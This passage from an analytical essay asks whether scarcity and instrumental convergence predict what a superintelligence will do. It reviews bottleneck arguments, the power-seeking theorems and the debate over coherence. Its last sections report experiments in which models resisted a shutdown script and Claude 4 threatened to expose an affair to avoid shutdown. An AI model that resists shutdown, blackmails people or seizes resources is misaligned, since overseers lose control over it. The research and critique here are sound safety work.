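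Simpler explanations would fit just as well. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a sensitive balance, use heavy lead balls, and shut out drafts. Evidence favoring Einstein over Newton was even harder to get. It came from centuries of observations of Mercury, whose orbit drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and from photographs of starlight during an eclipse. titotal also revealed that the article's sample pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that did not include general relativity.

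Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine would have the theory under consideration, while titotal took him to mean that it would give the theory a fairly high probability. Yudkowsky has a case for the weaker claim, and one of titotal's own rival explanations, the spaceship, supports it. Einstein started towards general relativity from the thought that somebody in a closed room cannot tell gravity from the acceleration of the room, and a machine that took the spaceship seriously might follow the same path. But the video could not show which explanation was right, because gravity and an accelerating spaceship would produce the same picture.

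In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky imagines another Earth whose physicists insist that nobody could have reached general relativity without many more experiments. Einstein reached it before anyone had measured starlight bending or clocks running slow in strong gravity. But he had much more to work from than a falling apple, including Newton's mechanics, the theory of electromagnetism and precise experiments showing that different materials fall at the same rate.

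A real superintelligence would start with our libraries, as titotal concedes. It could probably draw conclusions from existing data that people have missed. But if nobody has recorded what a new drug does to the liver after ten years of use, and nothing already recorded depends on the answer, someone has to collect that data.

### Waiting for the world

In the 1998 discussion, the philosopher Max More argued that even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for them to finish. To change the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. Physical changes would be slow unless advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed, so a superintelligence would mostly have to work at the pace of the organizations around it. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity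 visibly improved.

More was thinking of one superintelligence or a few, and he granted that large numbers would speed things up. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of one system working at once, but he still expects bottlenecks. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares the situation to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring pilots. He argues that once intelligence is plentiful, progress depends on how fast the outside world moves, whether the data exist, how chaotic or complex the subject is, what people will permit, and the laws of physics. Even so, he thinks AI could speed up progress in biology at least tenfold.

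A formula that engineers use for computers, Amdahl's law, shows what this estimate requires. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor k, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If half of a project's time is spent thinking and half waiting, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed. To make the project ten times faster, AI would have to remove nine tenths of the time, which means cutting the waiting too. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* agrees with Amodei that slow experiments are a major obstacle. Biologists still don't know what hundreds of genes do in *E. coli*, the microbe they have studied most.

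A superintelligence could shorten the wait for experimental results in several ways. With better judgment, it would need fewer experiments because it would waste fewer on bad ideas. It could run 1,000 cultures side by side in the time that one takes. It could also replace some experiments with simulations, which save the most time where people have already collected the data. In February 2025 Google reported that its "AI co-scientist" had taken two days to propose how certain genes spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same answer after about ten years and had not yet published it. The system had the team's earlier papers to work from, and people could recognize its answer as right only because the team had done the experiments. In the same month, Europe's main weather-forecasting center began regular forecasts with an AI model that it found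 up to 20% better than its physics-based one on some measures. That model had learned from decades of recorded weather.

Designing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took far less time than getting it authorized. The company settled the design in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so a perfect designer could have saved only two days. American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later.

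Yet eleven months was unusually fast for a vaccine, mainly because usual practice changed. Governments paid for factories before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked, and stages of testing overlapped. Some of the remaining delay was biological, since the second dose came four weeks after the first and immunity takes time to develop. The trial also had to wait until enough of its 30,000 volunteers had caught the virus by chance. Infecting volunteers on purpose would have been quicker, so part of that wait was an ethical choice.

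| Delay | Set by nature | Set by present practice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a vaccine | Immunity takes weeks to develop | Stages run one after another, and nobody infects volunteers on purpose |
| Breeding a new wheat | Each generation has to grow | Breeders have limited space and staff |
| Building a power station | Concrete has to harden, and heavy parts take time to move | Permits, bidding and finance |
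| Getting people to agree | People need time to read, talk and sleep | Committees meet monthly, and the law requires signatures |

### How long will institutions slow AI down?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the right-hand column to matter for a long time. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the making of useful products and from their spread, which requires people and organizations to adapt. The two expect the full effects to take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) applies this even to AI that improves itself, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system. It argues that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the AI. The phrase "and should be" makes this partly advice. External limits work only while people keep them in place, and a system that could copy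 itself onto stolen computers would not need anyone to deploy it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), describes both predictions as already falsified or soon to be. Chatbots have matched or beaten human persuaders in several experiments, but most of these measured what people said they believed, not whether they acted against their own interests, so they don't refute the prediction as worded. The experiments do weaken More's argument, because a system that persuades people well could get money and cooperation sooner than he assumed.

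Some institutional delays are also useful. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) mocks writers who treat AGI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave "only pure, undiluted progress". A drug trial is slow partly because of paperwork, but it also shows whether the drug works. A superintelligence that abolished the trial would have to find that out another way or act without knowing.

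A forecaster can rely on the natural delays whatever the superintelligence's goals are. No agent can observe the effects of taking a drug for ten years in less than ten years, though it might estimate them from animals or simulations and accept some risk of being wrong. Whether a superintelligence would wait for a regulator's approval depends on its goals and on what people could do to stop it.

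## If it has goals, does scarcity tell us what it will do?

Physical limits rule out some of an agent's options but don't determine which of the remaining ones it will choose, as the 1998 debate showed. A rock is also subject to every physical limit, but that doesn't imply it will do anything.

To predict behavior from scarcity, a forecaster must also assume that the system has final goals and chooses its actions because it expects them to serve those goals. We need experiments to find out whether real AI systems are that consistent. Defenders of predictability claim that if a system is, we can foresee some of what it will do without knowing its goals.

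Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the idea with explorers who land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can't tell whether it makes cars or computers, but they conclude that somebody built it for a purpose, because moving materials and energy efficiently helps with so many purposes. A forecaster hopes to reason in the other direction, predicting the means a superintelligence will use without knowing its goal.

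### Design, inheritance and convergent reasons

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) starts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. This seems to make prediction harder. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill could serve any end, including the park benches he imagined in 1998.

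He nevertheless sees three routes to predicting what a superintelligence would do. One is design, which means finding out what goal the makers want the system to have, as in his track hypothesis. This works only if they succeed in giving it that goal. Another is inheritance. A machine that closely copied a particular human brain might keep that person's motives, though copying or later improvements could corrupt them.

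The third route is through what he calls convergent instrumental reasons, which an agent would have whatever its final goal. Prediction by this route should work better as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. This is also the only route that starts from scarcity, since the other two, design and inheritance, depend on facts about a particular system and its makers.

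### The argument in six steps

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives", and Bostrom developed it into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals tend to share certain instrumental goals. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Every action and every computation uses space, time, matter and energy, which are limited.
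2. Most final goals can therefore be achieved more fully, or more surely, with more of these resources.
3. A competent agent does whatever it expects to serve its final goals best.
4. So an agent with almost any final goal will try to acquire resources.
5. If its goal concerns the future, it can usually do more for the goal by being there to work on it, so it will try to keep itself running.
6. If its final goal changed, it would stop working toward the present one, so it will try to prevent such changes.

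The argument doesn't depend on machines having instincts like ours. Bostrom points out that most people have no drive to file tax returns but do it anyway, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. Similarly, an agent that placed no value on its own existence might still avoid destruction because it had work to finish.

The agent also won't necessarily seize resources or try to survive. Arbital notes that a chess program usually protects its pawns but will give one up if that leads to checkmate. Similarly, a machine that could hand its work over to a better copy might switch itself off. We could predict that something will keep pursuing the goal, but the particular steps would be as hard to foresee as Deep Blue's moves.

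Physics supplies only step 1. The other steps rest on claims about goals and about rational choice, and philosophers have attacked most of them.

### Goals that need only a little

Step 2 includes the claim that most goals benefit from more resources. According to Arbital, an agent would want every joule of energy it could get if, for every plan it might follow, there were another plan that used one more joule and that it expected to do better. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible meets this condition. The goal of keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible also meets it, though less obviously, because the agent could use more energy to build a stronger fortress around the button and make more repairs to it.

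Other goals are satiable: an agent can fully achieve them with limited resources and gains nothing from more. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin gives the example of buying a stick of gum, for which a dollar is as good as a million dollars. He adds that extra wealth can even defeat a goal, such as belonging to the middle class.

Bostrom replies with the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to keep checking. Suppose the chance of an undetected mistake is 1% and each inspection halves it. The first inspection adds half a percentage point to the agent's chance of success, and the 13th adds about one in a million. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if inspecting has no downside for the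 agent, it has no reason to stop.

The reply depends heavily on that last condition. If each inspection carried a one-in-a-million risk of bending a clip, the agent would stop after 13 inspections. It would also stop if it had anything else to do with its time, or if its makers had built in a penalty for using resources. Arbital accepts that an agent with a bounded task and such a penalty would probably take only what it needed. The example of the 32 paperclips shows that a modest-sounding goal can have no stopping point, but a small downside to continuing is enough to provide one.

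It is easy to give examples of both satiable and open-ended goals, but "most goals" has no clear meaning until somebody says how to count them. Arbital proposes listing all the short computer programs that could describe a goal, and calling a strategy convergent if it looks best for at least 90% of them. It predicts that resource acquisition would pass, because most programs wouldn't happen to specify both a bounded task and a penalty. Nobody has done the count, and Sharadin sees no reason to expect that open-ended goals would make up most of the list. The result would also depend on the programming language, and engineers don't choose goals by picking programs at random.

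### Better than what?

Sharadin also argues that when we say resources promote a goal by making success more likely, we have to specify what we are comparing them with. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources serves almost any goal better than acquiring none, but this isn't alarming, because an agent will rarely have to choose between those two. It would be alarming if extreme amounts served almost any goal better than moderate amounts, but the stick of gum example shows that they don't.

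He draws a comparison with a man called Brett, who would do better at nearly anything by eating people than by eating poison. This gives people no reason to fear Brett unless he has nothing else to eat.

Arbital agrees that to show agents will converge on a strategy, one has to show that it beats the best alternative. If you want to get to San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket serves your goal better than staying at home, but you won't do it if somebody else sells the ticket for $400. Arbital argues that acquiring resources passes this test for open-ended goals. If an unopposed agent could make 10^55 paperclips by using most of the stars within reach, we shouldn't expect it to do something else unless that would make more. This is a good argument for the paperclip case, but it doesn't help with the gum example.

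Even for open-ended goals, Sharadin replies, having a fortune is different from pursuing one. He would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources is difficult, and trying to do so can fail in worse ways than a modest attempt. Bostrom expects the difficulty to shrink as technology improves. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, one successful launch is enough to reach a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet might then collect distant matter to build defenses for it, or computers to work out how best to run it. But he concedes that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack such technology or have rivals of similar power.

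Sharadin also considers an account of promotion on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. On this account, acquiring energy doesn't promote the goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach, because it doesn't increase the number of grains counted. But an agent that planned this way would never see a reason to make a tool. The account may capture one sense of "promote", but it is a poor guide to what a competent planner would do.

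### Taking from places it doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the step about acquiring resources into a set of theorems. Their model universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. The agent has a stock of resources and decides at every moment how much to use in each region. Its actions may use resources up or produce new ones. When it has finished, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

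U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the score the agent gives it. If the agent gives every state of a region the same score, it is indifferent to that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it needs and also produces some new ones, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose a region the agent is indifferent to offers a cheap lunch, and the resources gained would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best strategy then takes resources from that region.

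The proof also covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores it could give the region. If it can gain more than Δ elsewhere by using the region's resources, it will take them.

Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions. Region A, which the agent cares about, contains 0000, and region B, which it doesn't care about, contains 1010.

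If the agent leaves B alone, it can score at most 2, by burning two of A's bits and turning the other two into 1s. If it burns all four bits in B, it can turn A into 1111 and score 4, so it burns B. If it valued 1s in B as much as in A, it would score highest by burning three of the six 0s and turning the other three into 1s. In both cases, B no longer reads 1010, which is a loss for anyone who wanted it to stay that way.

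One objection to the theorems' relevance is that the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that powerful agents would therefore leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent that can take resources both here and elsewhere will do so unless taking them from one place uses more resources than it yields.

The model makes this reasoning precise, but it assumes much of what a critic would dispute. The agent finds the best possible strategy, which no real system could do in a complicated world. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to people who already found the argument obvious. The theorems are mainly useful for showing exactly what the argument depends on, namely whether the agent gains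 more resources than it uses to get them and how much it cares about the place they come from.

### Two doors

Step 5, about self-preservation, also has a formal version, and a small example illustrates most of the idea. An agent must choose between two doors. The right-hand door lets it pick one of three outcomes, A, B or C, while the left-hand door leads only to outcome D. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same distribution and assume there are no ties. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the right-hand door with probability 3/4.

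If an agent with random values chooses between two doors, one with n outcomes behind it and the other with m, it will choose the first with probability n/(n + m). If the first door means being switched off and the second leads to a million different futures, the agent will almost certainly choose to stay on.

The 3/4 depends on every part of the setup:

| Change to the example | Probability that the agent goes right |
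|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| A, B and C always have the same value as one another | 1/2 |
| The agent can't choose behind the right-hand door and gets A, B or C by lot (values spread evenly from 0 to 1) | 1/2 |
| Its makers tried to make it like D, whose value is spread evenly from 0 to 2 while the others run from 0 to 1 | 3/8 |

More outcomes help only if they differ in ways the agent cares about and it can choose among them. The influence of the agent's makers can also outweigh the advantage of having more outcomes.

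Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their environments are sets of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time. They define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. In one example, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, the state of being shut down has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

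The theorems apply to any reward function, without assuming that rewards are random. They consider all the ways of shuffling the function's numbers among the states. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right side offers a copy of everything on the left plus something more. If a shuffle makes left the better choice, swapping the numbers between matching states makes right better. Each shuffle that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right, so left can't be the better choice in a majority of shuffles.

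A similar argument applies to shutdown if the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually settle in any of several. Most shuffles therefore make it best to stay on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* guarantees only that at least half of them do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters for a small environment with three states to settle in besides shutdown, the same proportion as with the two doors. In the video game Pac-Man, where there are far more ways to keep playing than to die immediately, the share of reward functions that favor immediate death may be as low as one in a million.

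### Which goals are we counting?

These results are about optimal agents in small, fully known worlds, and Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complicated ones. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, and conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they haven't proved either claim. Keeping options open can also be harmless. For example, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase immediately, because that would leave it with fewer options.

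The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has studied what instrumental rationality would lead agents to do if their desires were random. He finds that they lean toward choices that leave them more choices later, but he thinks this gives only weak support to Bostrom's fears. Thorstad reports in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that Gallow argues that getting rid of humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with, and that agents who lean toward keeping their options won't necessarily lean toward making them as secure as possible.

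The formula for the two doors shows why the preference for more outcomes is often slight. If one door leads to 101 outcomes and the other to 100, an agent with random values has only a 50.2% chance (101/201) of choosing the larger set. Most everyday choices are closer to this than to a choice between a million outcomes and one. The counting argument is strongest for shutdown, because shutdown leaves an agent with almost nothing to choose from.

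Thorstad challenges the counting even there. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely between any two states, but all it does is count sheep. A large enough Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorems imply that most shuffles favor going in. If we accept this result, engineers can easily remove the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. If we reject it because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, we are no longer judging options by counting states, so we can't rely on that count in the argument about shutdown either.

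A defender can repair the argument by taking the second option. To an agent that doesn't care which sheep it counts, ten thousand ways of counting sheep are like outcomes A, B and C when all three have the same value, so the extra ways add nothing. The outside world contains things that different agents care about a great deal, such as cures, paperclips and company, and a switched-off agent can't choose any of them. Many agents would still avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, but that conclusion now depends on a premise about their goals, that they care about things in the outside world, which the theorems don't establish.

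Thorstad also objects that a result about shuffles reveals little about any particular agent. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3, the states on the left 2 and those on the right 1. It will shut itself down because it acts on its actual values, even though swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would send it right. A natural reply is that nobody knows exactly which values a machine will end up with, so a forecaster has to consider the ones it could easily have had. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose good rewards and that some shuffles are more likely than others, but they warn that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage the bad kind of power-seeking. The question then becomes how accurately people can aim at the reward function they want, rather than how many reward functions there are.

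### Would it protect its goal?

Step 6, the claim that an agent will try to prevent changes to its final goal, faces an objection about timing. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that being rational about means only requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has at the time. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so giving it up doesn't violate this requirement. Suppose a machine makes paperclips as well as it can until noon, then changes its goal and makes staples as well as it can. It never neglects a goal while it has that goal.

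A defender of step 6 can reply that if the machine foresees the switch at eleven o'clock and could easily prevent it, then preventing it would serve the goal the machine has at that time, which is about how many paperclips there will be. An agent that picks whichever plan it expects to produce the most paperclips will block the change. Gallow likewise finds that agents with random desires lean toward preserving them. The objection does show that an agent can change its goals without being irrational. It also still applies to agents that don't plan ahead in this way, or whose goals concern only what they are doing at the moment, because neither would have a reason to resist the change.

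Bostrom himself lists several situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might drop a part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory but will almost never matter. Or it might want to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. People sometimes do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to care about the child for its own sake.

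### Having a reason and acting on it

Step 3 holds that a competent agent does whatever serves its goals best. Certain things, such as money or power, may help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, but Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis is wrong to infer that agents with those goals will pursue them. His reason is that an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his projects, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

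An agent may want resources without going to extremes to get them. Most people want to be paid, but few are willing to rob for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe requires agents to pursue power to an extreme degree, and that the usual defenses of the argument don't show that they will. Turner and colleagues define power only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent might seek it in order to save whales.

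The bank example is less reassuring for an agent without anything like Thorstad's scruples. If step 3 refers to all of an agent's goals taken together, his refusal to rob banks is consistent with it, since robbing a bank doesn't serve his goals best. An agent that cared only about the digits of pi would have no such reason to hold back, although it might still fear getting caught. So the objection doesn't refute step 3, but it means that a forecaster has to know what else the agent cares about, and how much.

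Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion using decision theory. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal but thinks it may not help much with prediction, because we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power unless we know what it wants. Suppose an agent can have either a shipyard, which gives it more power to explore the sea, or an observatory, which gives it more power to study the stars. If we know only that it seeks power, we can't tell which it will choose.

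But that difficulty doesn't arise for an agent that could have both the shipyard and the observatory, along with almost everything else. So Tarsney finds convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This gives a forecaster some reason to worry more about very capable systems than about weak ones, even if their goals are the same.

What survives the objections is a conditional tendency, whose strength depends on the agent's goals and on its opportunities:

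| | Resources are costly or risky to get | Resources are cheap and safe to get |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable goal, such as 32 paperclips | It takes what it needs and stops | It may go on taking more in order to be surer of success, unless something it cares about gives it a reason to stop |
| Open-ended goal, such as the digits of pi | It takes more until the next unit costs more than it is worth | It keeps taking, except from places it cares enough about |

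All four predictions assume a competent agent whose goals concern the future. The prediction at the bottom right is the strongest, and it covers the case Omohundro and Bostrom mostly had in mind. Two superintelligences facing the same physical limits could fall into different boxes because one had easier access to energy or because its makers had given it a different task. A forecaster who didn't know which box a system was in could still reasonably expect it not to throw away useful resources when keeping them had no downside. To predict how much more it would take, and from whom, the forecaster would have to find out its goals and the downsides it would face in taking more.

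## Do capable AI systems behave like consistent goal-seekers?

Predictions from scarcity apply to coherent agents, whose choices consistently pursue one stable set of goals. A machine that stockpiled energy on Monday and gave it all away on Tuesday for no reason would not be coherent. Some theorists have argued that every sufficiently capable agent will become coherent, because incoherence wastes resources. Their argument has gaps, so it matters how consistently real AI systems behave when researchers test them.

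### How to pump money out of an agent

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers.

1. The agent starts with C. A trader offers it B in exchange for C and a penny, and it accepts.
2. The trader offers A in exchange for B and a penny, and it accepts.
3. The trader offers C in exchange for A and a penny. It prefers C to A, so it accepts again.

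The agent has C again and is three pennies poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent has no money left, so philosophers call it a money pump. It wouldn't work on an agent with transitive preferences, one that prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

Transitivity is one of four conditions in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Another is completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The other two, continuity and independence, concern how the agent compares gambles. An agent that meets all four acts as though it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average weighted by probability. For example, it would choose an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5, over a certain utility of 4. *Absolutist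 AI* (2023) describes how the argument applies to AI: a sufficiently advanced agent will notice that others could exploit it, which gives it an incentive to meet the conditions.

An agent could also notice what the trader was doing and refuse the first swap. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2013) offers a version of the argument designed to get around this response. But *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* (Levy 2014) explains that the standard objections show how an agent can avoid exploitation without giving up its irrational preferences. If an agent can keep both its money and its circular preferences, the threat of losing money gives forecasters no reason to expect coherence.

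The conditions also describe preferences at a single moment, while a money pump takes time. Someone who sells her skis every spring and buys another pair every autumn loses money each year, but only because her preferences change with the season.

### Avoiding losses without a utility function

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no theorem proves that an agent is liable to choose something worse by its own standards unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. AI safety researchers had often written that such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that meets their conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, but they didn't prove that an agent that fails to meet them will lose anything. Money pump arguments are meant to show that it will, but Thornley argues that they rely on substantive assumptions that may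 well be false.

The weakest condition is completeness. Suppose Ana can't choose between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still couldn't choose if the Paris job paid €500 less. Her preferences are incomplete, because if she were exactly indifferent between the two jobs, the pay cut would make her prefer Rome. She might swap the Paris job for the Rome job, then swap that for the lower-paid Paris job, and end up €500 worse off.

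But she can avoid this by never accepting anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the Paris job at full pay, she will refuse it at lower pay. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that a 2023 paper by Petersen turns this kind of answer into a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

An observer couldn't predict from Ana's original preferences how her rule will fill the gaps in them, because that depends on which offers she happens to receive first. A defender of coherence may still be right that she eventually looks like someone with complete preferences. Once she has taken the Rome job, she acts exactly as if she preferred it to the Paris job with lower pay, and her rule fills in more gaps as she makes more choices.

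Gaps of this kind could affect whether a machine lets people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Under six conditions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen while it keeps running, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. The theorem doesn't cover agents with no preference between the two.

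### A robot that only twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that coherence alone doesn't imply any particular behavior. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes its expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to its exact series of twitches and 0 to every other possible history. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes a similar point, that expected utility "can trivially describe any behavior" when it applies to whole histories. Someone who knew only that a superintelligence was coherent therefore couldn't rule out any behavior.

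One reply is that nobody would pay for such a robot, because companies want agents that get results. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an objective. If we assume an agent's utility depends on a few things in the world, such as profit or working software, then coherence does affect how it behaves.

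This is a good reply, but it replaces a claim about all rational agents with a claim about what developers reward and what their systems learn from it. *Absolutist AI* notes that it is contentious whether reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize expected value, and that trainers can reward how an agent acts as well as the results. Real systems also can't find the best possible plan in a complicated world, so they have to take shortcuts. These shortcuts may make them inconsistent, and only experiments can show how inconsistent.

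### Two kinds of error

Suppose a woman weighs 70 kg. One bathroom scale always shows 73. Another shows 67 half the time and 73 the other half. The average squared error is 9 for both, but the first scale is consistently wrong, while the second is right on average and wrong every time. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance:

error = bias² + variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to study how AI models fail. A model's error would be mostly bias if it consistently pursued the wrong goal, and mostly variance if it did something different each time. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

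They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the programming problems, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. For safety questions without set answers, they measured only how much the replies varied.

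The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the team also compared answers to the same question. The longer answers were more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate. However, allowing the models more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign of incoherence rather than its cause.

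The effect of size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models got more questions right than smaller ones. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

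Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this less strongly than they seem to, because inconsistent answers don't imply inconsistent goals. A student who wants to pass an exam but doesn't know the answer to question 12 might guess B today and D tomorrow. The models could give probabilities instead of guessing, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

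The tasks also gave the models little chance to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The team believed the objectives they tested were close to the intended ones. They acknowledged that if developers train a system on the wrong objective, bias could come to dominate as the system gets more capable. Bostrom worries about systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended.

Error-incoherence is also a share of total error, so it can be high even when errors are small. If the true weight is 70, a scale that shows 69 or 71 has an error-incoherence of 1, but it is much more accurate than the one that always shows 73. A system that almost always achieved its goals would still count as highly incoherent if its few failures were random.

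Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems that optimize a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. This argument has the same weakness as counting possible goals, because engineers don't pick systems at random.

Variance may also be easier to reduce than bias. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, bias didn't change, but variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so the average of four answers had a quarter of the variance of a single answer. However, an agent acting in the real world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

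### Will a model let people switch it off?

Other experiments test directly for the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

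He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt them. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

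Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that the way to comply was to keep requesting problems. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. That information should have increased resistance in a model that valued its own survival, but it might not have mattered to one that only wanted the problems solved.

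In another widely reported experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. The model may have behaved as it would in a real company, or it may have been playing a role in what looked like a thriller.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) discusses role-play, ambiguous instructions and models that realize they are being tested as problems for this line of research. It also classifies InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues for the pursuit of instrumental goals, as a narrow test that mixes what models can do with what they tend to do. We can't infer from a high score on such a test how often a model would pursue instrumental goals in ordinary work.

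### Shortcuts in office work

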